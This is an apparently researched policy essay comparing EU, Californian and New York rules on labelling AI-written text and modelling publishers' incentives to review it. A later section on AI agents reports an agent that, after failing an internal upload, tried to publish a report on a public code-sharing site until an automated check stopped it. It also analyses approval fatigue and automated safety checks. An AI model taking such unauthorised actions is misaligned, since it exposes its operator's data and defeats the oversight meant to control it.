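The guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

| AI-generated or AI-altered text | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| Newspaper article under the editor-in-chief's control, with the publisher responsible | No |
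| Academic blog post after internal peer review, with the research centre responsible | No |
| Public safety warning that an official approved, with the agency responsible | No |
| Listed company's sustainability report, reviewed by compliance staff or similar professionals | No |
| AI-supported translation of a human-written article, after human review | No |
| Articles on EU policy that a website posts without review | Yes |
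| Articles that a second AI edits and a person checks only for grammar | Yes |
| Self-published book on climate change that nobody competent reviewed | Yes |

Some of these examples are looser than the definition. In one, the official only "approved" the safety warning, though she would presumably have to check its facts too. The guidelines also don't specify how much a reviewer needs to know about the subject or how long a review should take.

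### Who has to answer for the text

The second condition requires someone to hold ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including for the review. According to the Commission, this can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. Readers should be able to easily find out who is responsible and how to contact them, for example in a website's terms or a magazine's colophon (the notice that lists who produced it).

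This requires less than the British audit rule, because no individual has to put their name to a particular text. A newspaper company is already responsible for what it prints, so the condition adds little there. It could make more difference to an anonymous website, whose owner would have to identify themselves or label all the site's AI text.

The Commission wants authorities to interpret "editorial responsibility" in line with EU media law, where it means effective control over what appears, whether or not national law makes the controller liable. So a company that accepts editorial responsibility doesn't necessarily take on a new duty to pay for errors, but it does make itself easier to find and sue.

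### What the Code of Practice adds

Deployers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. Media organisations that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

Other signatories must have a policy for reviewing text before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the procedures and staff devoted to review. Signatories must also publish contact details for the responsible person, organisation or job function. But they don't have to record that anyone reviewed a particular text.

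This leaves a gap between the Code and the guidelines. The exemption depends on whether somebody reviewed each text, but a signatory can comply with the Code without keeping evidence of any individual review. The description of staff may be the most useful part for an inspector because it can help show whether reviewers had enough time. If a company lists two reviewers and publishes 1,000 articles a day, each has less than a minute per article in an eight-hour day, which isn't enough to check the facts.

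The Code's wording could also mislead signatories. It defines text that needs a label as text that has had no human review or editorial control "and" for which no one holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this would let a company publish unreviewed text without a label as long as it accepted editorial responsibility. Under the Act, text needs a label if it lacks either the review or the responsibility, and the Commission says the Code doesn't replace the Act.

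When supervising deployers that have signed the Code, authorities will focus on whether they follow it. Other deployers have to show that their own measures are adequate and can expect more requests for information. Authorities may also consider a signatory's compliance with the Code when they set a fine.

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the section for deployers, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). They include Lufthansa, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, and many small consultancies and advertising agencies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only the other section, on how developers mark AI output. The list doesn't show how many deployers plan to use the review exemption, because the section for deployers also covers deepfakes.

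### Dates, fines and enforcement

The labelling duty began on 2 August 2026. Texts that deployers published before then can stay unlabelled, but a text that AI wrote in July and a company published in September needs a label unless it qualifies for the exemption. Developers of existing systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to those systems' output, but deployers got no extra time.

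The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, while a small publisher with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €30,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcing, and many countries were slow to set them up. On 17 June, six weeks before the rule took effect, only nine of the 27 member states had clearly designated theirs, according to a tally on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had partly done so, and the status of the other six was unclear. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission acknowledges that effective enforcement depends on governments designating these authorities and giving them enough resources.

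No fine for unlabelled text appears to be public yet. That isn't surprising after four months, and it doesn't show that deployers are complying. Anyone can complain to an authority, but a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, whether AI wrote it and a person reviewed it, or whether the publisher is breaking the rule.

### A label doesn't remove liability

A deployer that labels a text remains liable for its content. Signatories to the Code acknowledge that labelling does not exempt them from other EU and national laws. If a website published a labelled AI-written article falsely accusing the two Munich publishers of running scams, the label would protect the website from a fine under Article 50(4), but the publishers could still bring a claim. They could bring the same claim against a website that reviewed the article and properly left off the label.

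A defendant might still argue that the label warned readers to be cautious, as OpenAI's warnings did in *Walters*. The argument would be weaker here, because the Code states that the label isn't meant to indicate how trustworthy the content is.

Under the EU rule, deployers face whatever liability national law imposes, whether or not they label the text. The label only spares them from having to review the text and identify someone responsible for it.

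### California's rule for medical messages

California's AB 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024), has been in force since 1 January 2025. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it, along with clear instructions for contacting a person. Letters and emails must carry the disclaimer at the top, online chats must display it throughout, and phone calls must include it at the start and end. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

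Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. A reviewed message can therefore omit both the disclaimer and the contact instructions, though the patient can presumably just reply to the clinic.

California's statute doesn't define "reviewed". A nurse who glances at a message for three seconds and clicks "send" has arguably read it, but the law doesn't require her to compare it with the patient's records, or to know the patient or the relevant field of medicine. The wording does rule out spot checks, so if a clinic reviews one message in ten, the other nine still need the disclaimer. The EU guidelines are stricter about the review itself. They rule out cursory approval and require relevant knowledge.

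California also doesn't separately require that someone hold responsibility for the message. This matters less because health professionals already answer to licensing boards and can face malpractice claims. A doctor who approves a message with the wrong dose can hardly defend herself by saying that AI wrote it.

The state's medical boards enforce the labelling rule for doctors, while clinics and hospitals face the usual licensing penalties. The boards planned to take complaints through their websites but had not set a start date by December 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

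AB 1979, a more recent California bill on AI systems that help clinicians make decisions, shows how amendments can weaken a duty to review. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), an earlier version would have required employers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that professionals used independent judgement when approving decisions. After amendments in July 2026, employers would only have to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals "retain" the ability to use their judgement. A hospital could meet that standard even if its doctors rarely disagreed with the AI.

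### Rules that keep the label after a review

Lawmakers could also require both the review and the label. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) describes such a provision in AB 3030 when it was still a bill. A reviewed message would have kept its disclaimer, with an added statement that a human had reviewed it. The final law doesn't include the provision.

Many academic journals also ask for both disclosure and review. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to disclose how they used AI and to review its output carefully. Reviewing the output doesn't exempt them from disclosing the AI. Authors remain responsible for the whole paper, and they can't list a chatbot as an author because it can't take that responsibility.

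New York's legislature has considered the FAIR News Act. According to its sponsors' announcement from the New York State Senate, the bill would require news organisations both to label AI content and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. Unlike in the EU, the review would not waive the labelling requirement.

The bill offered another way to avoid the label by excluding material that qualifies for copyright, according to Briefly's *A new bill in New York would require disclaimers on AI-generated news*. In the United States, copyright requires some human authorship, so such an exclusion rewards rewriting more than checking. An editor who confirms every fact in an AI draft and finds nothing to change has added no authorship, but rewriting the draft without checking any facts may add enough to qualify.

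Legislators passed an amended version in June 2026, by 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul doesn't appear to have signed or vetoed it yet. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an op-ed from a free-market think tank, calls the labelling requirement unworkable and constitutionally suspect, and argues that it would hurt the smallest outlets most. Another New York bill would go further and ban newspapers and magazines from publishing AI-produced issues without "significant human oversight", according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08451* (2025).

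In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. The bill was introduced after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including its two sponsors (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Hochul objected that the bill covered every generative AI system regardless of context, including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and might violate free-speech protections. The news bill is much narrower, so her first objection hardly applies. The free-speech objection could be harder to overcome, because American courts give newspapers strong protection against laws that dictate what they print.

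## Does the choice between a label and responsibility lead to more checking?

Under the EU's rule, a publisher of AI-written text can either label it, or be exempt from labelling by reviewing the text and taking responsibility for it. It can also break the law by doing neither and hoping to avoid detection. The exemption leads to more checking only if reviewing the text is less of a burden to the publisher than labelling it or hiding that AI wrote it.

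### What each choice costs

In the earlier example, a $20 check that finds 80% of errors reduces the average harm from $100 per text to $20.

Suppose a publisher that takes responsibility for a text pays for all the harm the text causes, while one that labels the text or hides its use of AI expects to pay for only 10%. Readers of labelled text may assume they have no claim, and victims of an anonymous website may never find its owner. Let L be what the label costs the publisher in lost readers and clients, and let F be the average fine it expects for leaving off a required label.

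| Choice | Cost of checking | Expected claims | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the text without reviewing it | $0 | $10 | L | $10 + L |
| Review the text and answer for it | $20 | $20 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither label nor review | $0 | $10 | F | $10 + F |

Reviewing is cheaper than labelling if the label costs more than the $30 review. Hiding is the cheapest choice if the expected fine is less than both the cost of the label and the cost of the review. If the label costs $50 and the expected fine is $5, hiding costs $15 in total, reviewing $40 and labelling $60, including $10 that applies to all three.

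A costly label therefore encourages both reviewing and hiding AI use. Requiring a large, off-putting label would lead to more reviews only if lawmakers also enforced the rule well enough to push the expected fine above $30.

That is hard to do with small publishers. A publisher with a turnover of €1 million faces a maximum EU fine of €30,000. If it posts 1,000 unreviewed articles a year and is certain to receive the maximum fine every year, the fine comes to only €30 per article. If the chance of that fine is one in ten, the expected cost is €3 per article.

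If the label doesn't reduce liability and every victim claims, labelling costs $100 + L, hiding costs $100 + F, and reviewing still costs $40, so reviewing is always the cheapest option. But this publisher would check its texts even without a labelling rule, because a $20 check saves it $80 in claims. The exemption can change behaviour only where publishers expect to escape most of their liability. Under EU law a label doesn't remove liability, so these are mainly publishers whose victims don't notice the error, can't prove their loss or don't sue.

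### Reviewing in name only

A deployer can also approve a text without reading it. Suppose a clinic using California's exemption for medical messages expected to pay for only 10% of the harm whatever it did. A real review would cost it $22 ($20 for the check and $2 in claims). Labelling an unread message would cost $10 in claims plus the cost of the label, so the clinic would prefer reviewing to labelling if the label cost more than $12. But approving the message unread would also remove the label, and would cost only the $10 in claims.

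If the clinic had to pay for all the harm, approving messages unread would cost $100, while really reviewing them would cost $40. Responsibility raises the cost of using the exemption from $22 to $40, but it gives those who use it a reason to read the text. In California, malpractice law partly provides that reason. The EU's condition is weaker than the example assumes, because editorial responsibility doesn't necessarily increase what a publisher owes.

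### What a label costs

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) covers 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how people react when someone admits to using AI. According to a summary from the researchers' university, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

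Adding that a human had reviewed the output did not prevent the drop. An early version of AB 3030 kept the disclaimer on reviewed messages, so a clinic could not have avoided the label's drawbacks by reviewing them. Exempting reviewed messages from the label gives clinics a reason to review.

A review might reassure clients about accuracy without changing their view that the designer took a shortcut, which could explain why mentioning human review doesn't help. In later work, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose AI use seem less typical of their profession, less committed to their work and less authentic. Otherwise, mentioning the review should restore some trust, because readers tend to take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved, according to *More Human or More AI?* (2026).

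*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) asked 40 people whether they would subscribe to a fictional news outlet, a measure closer to revenue than trust ratings are. Everyone first read four articles without labels. In two further sessions, one group read articles with a one-line AI label, and the other read articles with a detailed label that described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

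Readers would have subscribed after 50% of the sessions without labels, 44% of those with the short label and 28% of those with the detailed one. The study is small, and only the fall to 22% for detailed labels on mostly AI-written articles was statistically significant. Readers may also have been less interested by the later sessions, though this can't explain why the detailed label led to fewer subscriptions than the short one.

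If an article that earns $100 lost income in the same proportion, the short label would cost the publisher about $12 and the detailed one about $44. A review becomes cheaper than a label once the label costs more than $30, so only the detailed label would make reviewing the cheaper choice. The AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated or altered the text, but not how, so a publisher that wants to avoid reviewing would choose the short label.

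The drawback of labels could be even smaller in real life. Prajod and colleagues excluded six people from the analysis who hadn't noticed or read a label in at least one session, despite being told to read them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites another study in which labels didn't significantly affect how much people said they would engage with content.

Labels could also make readers check more. Prajod and colleagues let participants spend a token to see an article's source, and they did so for 31% of unlabelled articles, 42% of those with the short label and 46% of those with the detailed one. But a token revealed only the original outlet's logo and headline, so participants who spent one hadn't necessarily checked any of the article's claims. Their most common reason for spending one was interest in the topic.

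Labeling medical messages as AI-written seems to have almost no downside. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. The members read replies to imaginary patients, some written by doctors and some by GPT-3.5. Each reply had a notice that named AI or a human as the author, or no notice, and the notices weren't always true.

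An AI notice reduced satisfaction by 0.09 points on a five-point scale compared with no notice. About 78% of readers were satisfied with messages labelled as AI, and 81% with unlabelled messages. Readers preferred the replies AI had actually written to the doctors' replies by 0.30 points, so a clinic that switched to labelled AI messages would still have increased satisfaction. However, the researchers had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, and a clinic that relied on the label would not.

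Few patients would change doctors over a difference that small. AB 3030 also requires instructions for contacting a person alongside the disclaimer, and these may cost a clinic more. If one patient in ten phones and each call takes $15 of staff time, that adds $1.50 per message. Both costs are well below the cost of a review, so a clinic that reviews its messages probably does so for other reasons, such as malpractice claims or professional habit.

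The choice also depends on how much a text earns. If a label costs a publisher 20% of a text's income, L is $10 for an article that earns $50 and $100 for one that earns $500. The exemption therefore gives publishers more reason to review profitable texts than low-earning ones that a website produces by the thousand, even if both could do the same harm.

### Who hides their use of AI

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model creators on a platform such as YouTube who can avoid AI, use it openly or use it secretly. Viewers value labelled content less. The platform's detector catches some of the secret users, who then suffer the same loss as if they had labelled their work, plus a further loss of trust and a penalty.

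In the paper's illustration, the detector is right 60% of the time, and a creator caught hiding AI use loses another fifth of what viewers would have paid for labelled content. Without this penalty, a creator who uses AI admits it only if the label lowers the content's value by less than about 23%. With the penalty, that threshold rises to about 46%. Creators with the most to lose from a label are therefore the most likely to hide their AI use or give up AI.

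Wu and colleagues also find that the platform stops penalising undisclosed AI use once AI content is good enough, because labels reduce creators' income and the platform takes a share of it. A government regulator doesn't have this financial incentive. Their model also doesn't include the option of reviewing AI content, which would let creators who don't want the label avoid it honestly.

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different paper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

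False alarms can't explain much of this. The same detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with ChatGPT yet.

Most of these newspapers broke no law, because the United States does not generally require publishers to label AI-written news. The figures therefore show what publishers do when they face no fine for leaving out the label.

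Many of the flagged articles probably hadn't had a proper review either. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector had classed as AI-generated and found at least one made-up claim in 41 of them, compared with 5 of 100 human-written ones. If editors had caught 80% of the made-up claims, the drafts must have averaged at least two each before editing. That is possible, but more likely many editors checked little or nothing.

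Larger newspapers used AI less. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. Large papers have more reputation to lose, but they also have more staff to write articles.

When academic journals require disclosure but enforce it weakly, many authors seem to ignore the rule or misunderstand it. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. Its staff ran Pangram on abstracts submitted in 2024 and flagged about 23%, but fewer than a quarter of the authors with flagged abstracts had disclosed any AI use. Some of the others may have used AI only to polish their English and thought that didn't count.

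Better detectors make it riskier for publishers to hide their use of AI. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost even more trust in someone who was exposed by others than in someone who admitted to using AI, so a publisher that hides it risks losing trust as well as being fined. But a detector can show only that AI wrote a text, not that nobody reviewed it. A European publisher whose unlabelled article gets flagged can reply that an editor checked it, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require a record for each text. To test that claim, an inspector would have to look for mistakes that a real review should have caught.

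### How much a review catches

So far the example has assumed that a review finds 80% of errors. Doctors who review AI-drafted messages to patients may find far fewer.

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers made sure that four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

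At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors. Afterwards, 15 said they believed the drafts were safe to use.

These doctors had reviewed the messages in the sense that AB 3030 seems to require, so a clinic could have sent all 18 without a disclaimer. Some patients would have received dangerous advice with no sign that AI had written it. Metnick, Spinelli and Watson (2024), in *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare*, mention concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. They advise clinics to keep reviews from becoming a formality.

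If a review finds only 35% of errors, it prevents $35 of harm in the example instead of $80. That is still worth the review's $20 cost, but a deployer that takes responsibility for the text pays $85 in total, so the label would have to cost more than $75 for reviewing to be cheaper. A review that finds less than 20% of errors isn't worth doing. Five of the 20 doctors (25%) noticed the diabetic emergency, which is barely above that limit.

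The simulation had no real patients, so the doctors had less reason to be careful. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error. If only 2% did, doctors would see fewer errors and might pay less attention.

Evidence from real inboxes is somewhat more encouraging. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied 1,570 messages that patients sent to Stanford's clinics between October 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians used the AI's draft for only 132 of them. An AI checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft they used and 0.69 per draft they discarded.

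The clinicians therefore seem to have rejected many of the bad drafts, which is a kind of review. They were best at avoiding obvious problems such as incomplete answers, the wrong patient's data or the wrong name. Drafts that failed to send a patient for urgent care or didn't follow clinical guidelines made up a slightly larger share of the drafts they used. These errors could do the most harm. But clinicians may have corrected some of them before sending, and the AI checker's labels fully matched a doctor's for only half of 100 test messages.

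Other evidence from real inboxes suggests that doctors don't simply forward what the AI writes. In pilot projects covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. Unlike Biro's doctors, who had to work from the drafts, doctors in a clinic can ignore them.

Reading drafts takes time even when doctors don't use them. If Stanford's clinicians read every draft, they read about 12 for each one they used. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). If reviewing a draft takes longer than writing a reply, a clinic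 that wants to avoid the label would do better to write the reply without AI. The rule would then lead to fewer AI messages instead of more checking.

How many errors reviewers catch also depends on what they can compare the text with. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. A doctor can compare a transcript with what she remembers saying, but she has to think of a warning about blood clots herself to notice that a draft has left it out.

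Edits also don't show whether someone has checked the facts. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, watched nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Many of their edits adapted a generic answer to local practice rather than correcting an error. Some doctors told the AI what to change instead of rewriting the text themselves, which took less effort but introduced new mistakes.

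Doctors also differ in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of AI-drafted notes of clinic visits, doctors left 143 of 960 notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A doctor who changes nothing may have read the note carefully and found it correct, so an inspector can't tell from the lack of edits whether she reviewed it.

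### Four rules compared

A review exemption is one of several rules lawmakers could choose. The table compares it with a disclaimer that the deployer can use freely, a label that stays on even if someone reviews the text, and responsibility that the deployer can't disclaim.

| Rule | Who checks | What the rule rewards | How deployers evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disclaimer | Recipients, if they can and do. Deployers with a reputation to protect may also check. | Producing a lot of output cheaply | They have no need to. Posting the notice is enough. |
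| Mandatory label | Mostly the same people as without the label, though it may make some readers more careful | Avoiding AI, or hiding it | Leaving off the label |
| Review exemption | The deployer, if a review costs less than the label or the expected fine | Having a person review the text | Approving texts unread, or hiding the use of AI |
| Responsibility that the deployer can't disclaim | The deployer, if it expects to pay for enough of the harm (more than 25% in the example) | Preventing errors by the cheapest method | Being hard to find, having no money to pay claims, or relying on victims not to sue |

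The EU exemption rewards only human review, however few errors it finds, whereas a deployer that has to pay for errors benefits from any method that prevents them, including software. Chen and colleagues' checker found 58% of the specific errors that a doctor identified in the test messages, although more than half of its warnings were wrong. A clinic could have its doctors read only the passages the software flags, which might catch more errors per hour than having them read everything.

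Liability works badly, however, when each victim loses little or nobody can trace the harm. A false claim in a local news article might slightly mislead 10,000 readers, none of whom would sue. An exemption can still help in such cases, because the publisher can omit the label as soon as it reviews the text, even if nobody proves harm. This is probably the best argument for applying the exemption to published text.

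The two rules also support each other. Responsibility discourages publishers from approving output they haven't read, and the threat of a label gives publishers who rarely face claims a reason to accept that responsibility. The weakness is that a publisher can claim the exemption without checking the output if an authority can't tell a real review from a click and victims don't sue.

Readers also lose information when a publisher takes responsibility instead of using a label. According to *More Human or More AI?*, they want to know when AI has written a text even if a person has reviewed it. A rule requiring both a label and a review would give them that information, but publishers would then need another incentive to review properly, such as inspections or liability.

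### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study appears to have measured whether Article 50(4) or AB 3030 has led to more checking. The EU rule is still new, but AB 3030 has been in force for almost two years, and hospitals' computer systems already hold much of the data needed to study its effect.

The nearest thing to European evidence is *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (August 2026), an exploratory audit. It found that 11 of 84 organisations clearly stated who was responsible for the content and three clearly disclosed AI use. It didn't establish how many of the others used AI, and a website can't show whether anyone checked its texts.

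Stanford's messages span 1 January 2025, the day AB 3030 took effect, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare the messages before and after that date. One month of data under the new law would have been too little for that comparison. A better study would follow clinics in the same hospital group on both sides of California's border. Researchers could compare how long doctors kept each draft open and how many serious errors remained in the messages they sent. If doctors in California began approving more drafts without catching more errors, the exemption would have led them to sign off more often but not to check more carefully.

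To test the EU rule, researchers could repeat Russell and colleagues' audit on news sites in the EU and Britain, using articles from before and after August 2026. They would need to fact-check the AI-written articles that carry no label. If the exemption works, false claims in those articles should become rarer in the EU than in Britain, either because editors catch more of them or because publishers start labelling the articles they haven't checked. Counting labels too would help separate the two explanations.

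## How do the incentives change when AI agents act on someone's behalf?

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using other software. It might buy supplies, write to customers or change a company's code. A landlord who asks a chatbot whether he may turn away a tenant with a housing voucher can read the answer and reconsider. If he hands his rental inbox to an agent, the agent can send the rejection itself.

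When an agent acts on someone's behalf, an error can take effect before anyone reviews it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. Without the check, strangers could have copied the report before anyone took it down.

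Each task also has many steps, and any of them can go wrong. Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of an error. If errors are independent, about 22% of 50-step tasks contain at least one (1 − 0.995^50), and 63% of 200-step tasks do. In practice, errors may cluster, because an agent that misreads its instructions at step 3 may get the next 47 steps wrong too. For the same error rate per step, fewer tasks then go wrong, but those that do contain more errors.

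The people harmed may also have seen no notice. All the tenant gets is an email.

### What supervision costs

Suppose 5 of the 50 steps are irreversible, such as making a payment, emailing a customer or deleting a record. An error in one of these causes $2,000 of harm, while an error in any other step costs $40 to undo. If nobody supervises the agent, the expected harm is $50 from the irreversible steps (5 × 0.5% × $2,000) and $9 from the other 45. Checking a step takes about a minute, costs $2 and catches 80% of errors.

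| Supervision | Cost of checking | Expected harm left | Total per task | Deployer's cost if it pays for 10% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $59 | $59 | $5.90 |
| Approve every step | $100 | $11.80 | $111.80 | $101.18 |
| Approve only the irreversible steps | $10 | $19 | $29 | $11.90 |
| Audit one task in ten afterwards | $10 | $59 | $69 | $15.90 |

Approving every step costs more than the harm it prevents, but approving only the irreversible steps is well worth the cost. An audit comes too late to fix the task it examines, so it helps only if the deployer acts on its findings. If audits led to changes that halved the error rate, the total would fall to $39.50. Audits are most useful when nobody can tell in advance which steps will matter.

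A deployer with an effective disclaimer would not supervise the agent. Approving the irreversible steps costs $10 and prevents $40 of harm, so the deployer would do so only if it bore more than 25% of the harm. This is the same threshold as in the earlier example of a chatbot's answers.

A developer that disclaims responsibility for an AI agent's actions does not have to check those actions or bear the harm they cause. An approval prompt takes almost no effort to add and lets the developer argue later that the user agreed to the action. The developer's main reason to limit prompts is that customers find them annoying.

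### How much work there is to check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of mostly software tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months.

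If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, a supervisor needs six minutes to check a one-hour task and 2.7 hours to check a 27-hour one. She can't skip the check, because the agent fails half the time on tasks that long. If she runs ten agents at once on 27-hour tasks, she has 27 hours of checking to do.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of up to that size could put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

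Agents also seem to manage much shorter tasks in ordinary work than METR's trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on that trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Shorter tasks aren't necessarily easier to supervise, because much office work, unlike METR's newer tasks, doesn't have answers that a computer can check.

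### What people do at the approval prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", because people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

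In the example, 99.5% of steps are correct, so a perfect supervisor would approve 99.5% of them. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

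Anthropic ran the study to support its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. It made the check the default for most non-enterprise customers in August 2026. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't hurt them. The low stakes could explain why they caught so little, but not why they caught less later on, since the stakes didn't change. The people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest, which could explain some of the decline.

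If real supervisors are this poor at catching errors, liability won't make their approval worthwhile. When they catch 17% of errors, having them approve the five irreversible steps prevents $8.50 of harm but costs $10, so a fully liable deployer would skip it and look for something better. Software that caught 89% of those errors would prevent $44.50 of harm. Adding a human approver would help only slightly. In the experiment, the testers caught just six dangerous commands that the software missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A law that gave credit only for human approval would push deployers towards the weaker check.

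Independent evidence also suggests that people scrutinise an agent's actions less than its finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

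Some of this is sensible, since the developers were least likely to skip close review for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21% often did) and most likely to skip it for internet access and connected tools (36%). But knowing about the risks didn't seem to make them more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may not be typical.

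As people gain experience, they seem to move from approving steps to watching the agent work. According to notes at jc-aiwiki on an earlier Anthropic study, new users use automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and the most experienced users in over 40%, while the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as supervision changing form rather than disappearing. That is fair for work that people can stop and redo, but interrupting an agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made.

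Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that didn't tell them what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

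### When there is too much code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so reviewers had much more work to check.

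At one company, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company hadn't disclaimed anything, owned the code, and would suffer if it failed, yet human review still declined. So if people check less after a company adopts both agents and a disclaimer, that wouldn't show that the disclaimer caused the drop.

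It is also unclear whether the lost reviews mattered. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which He et al. treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't capture slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

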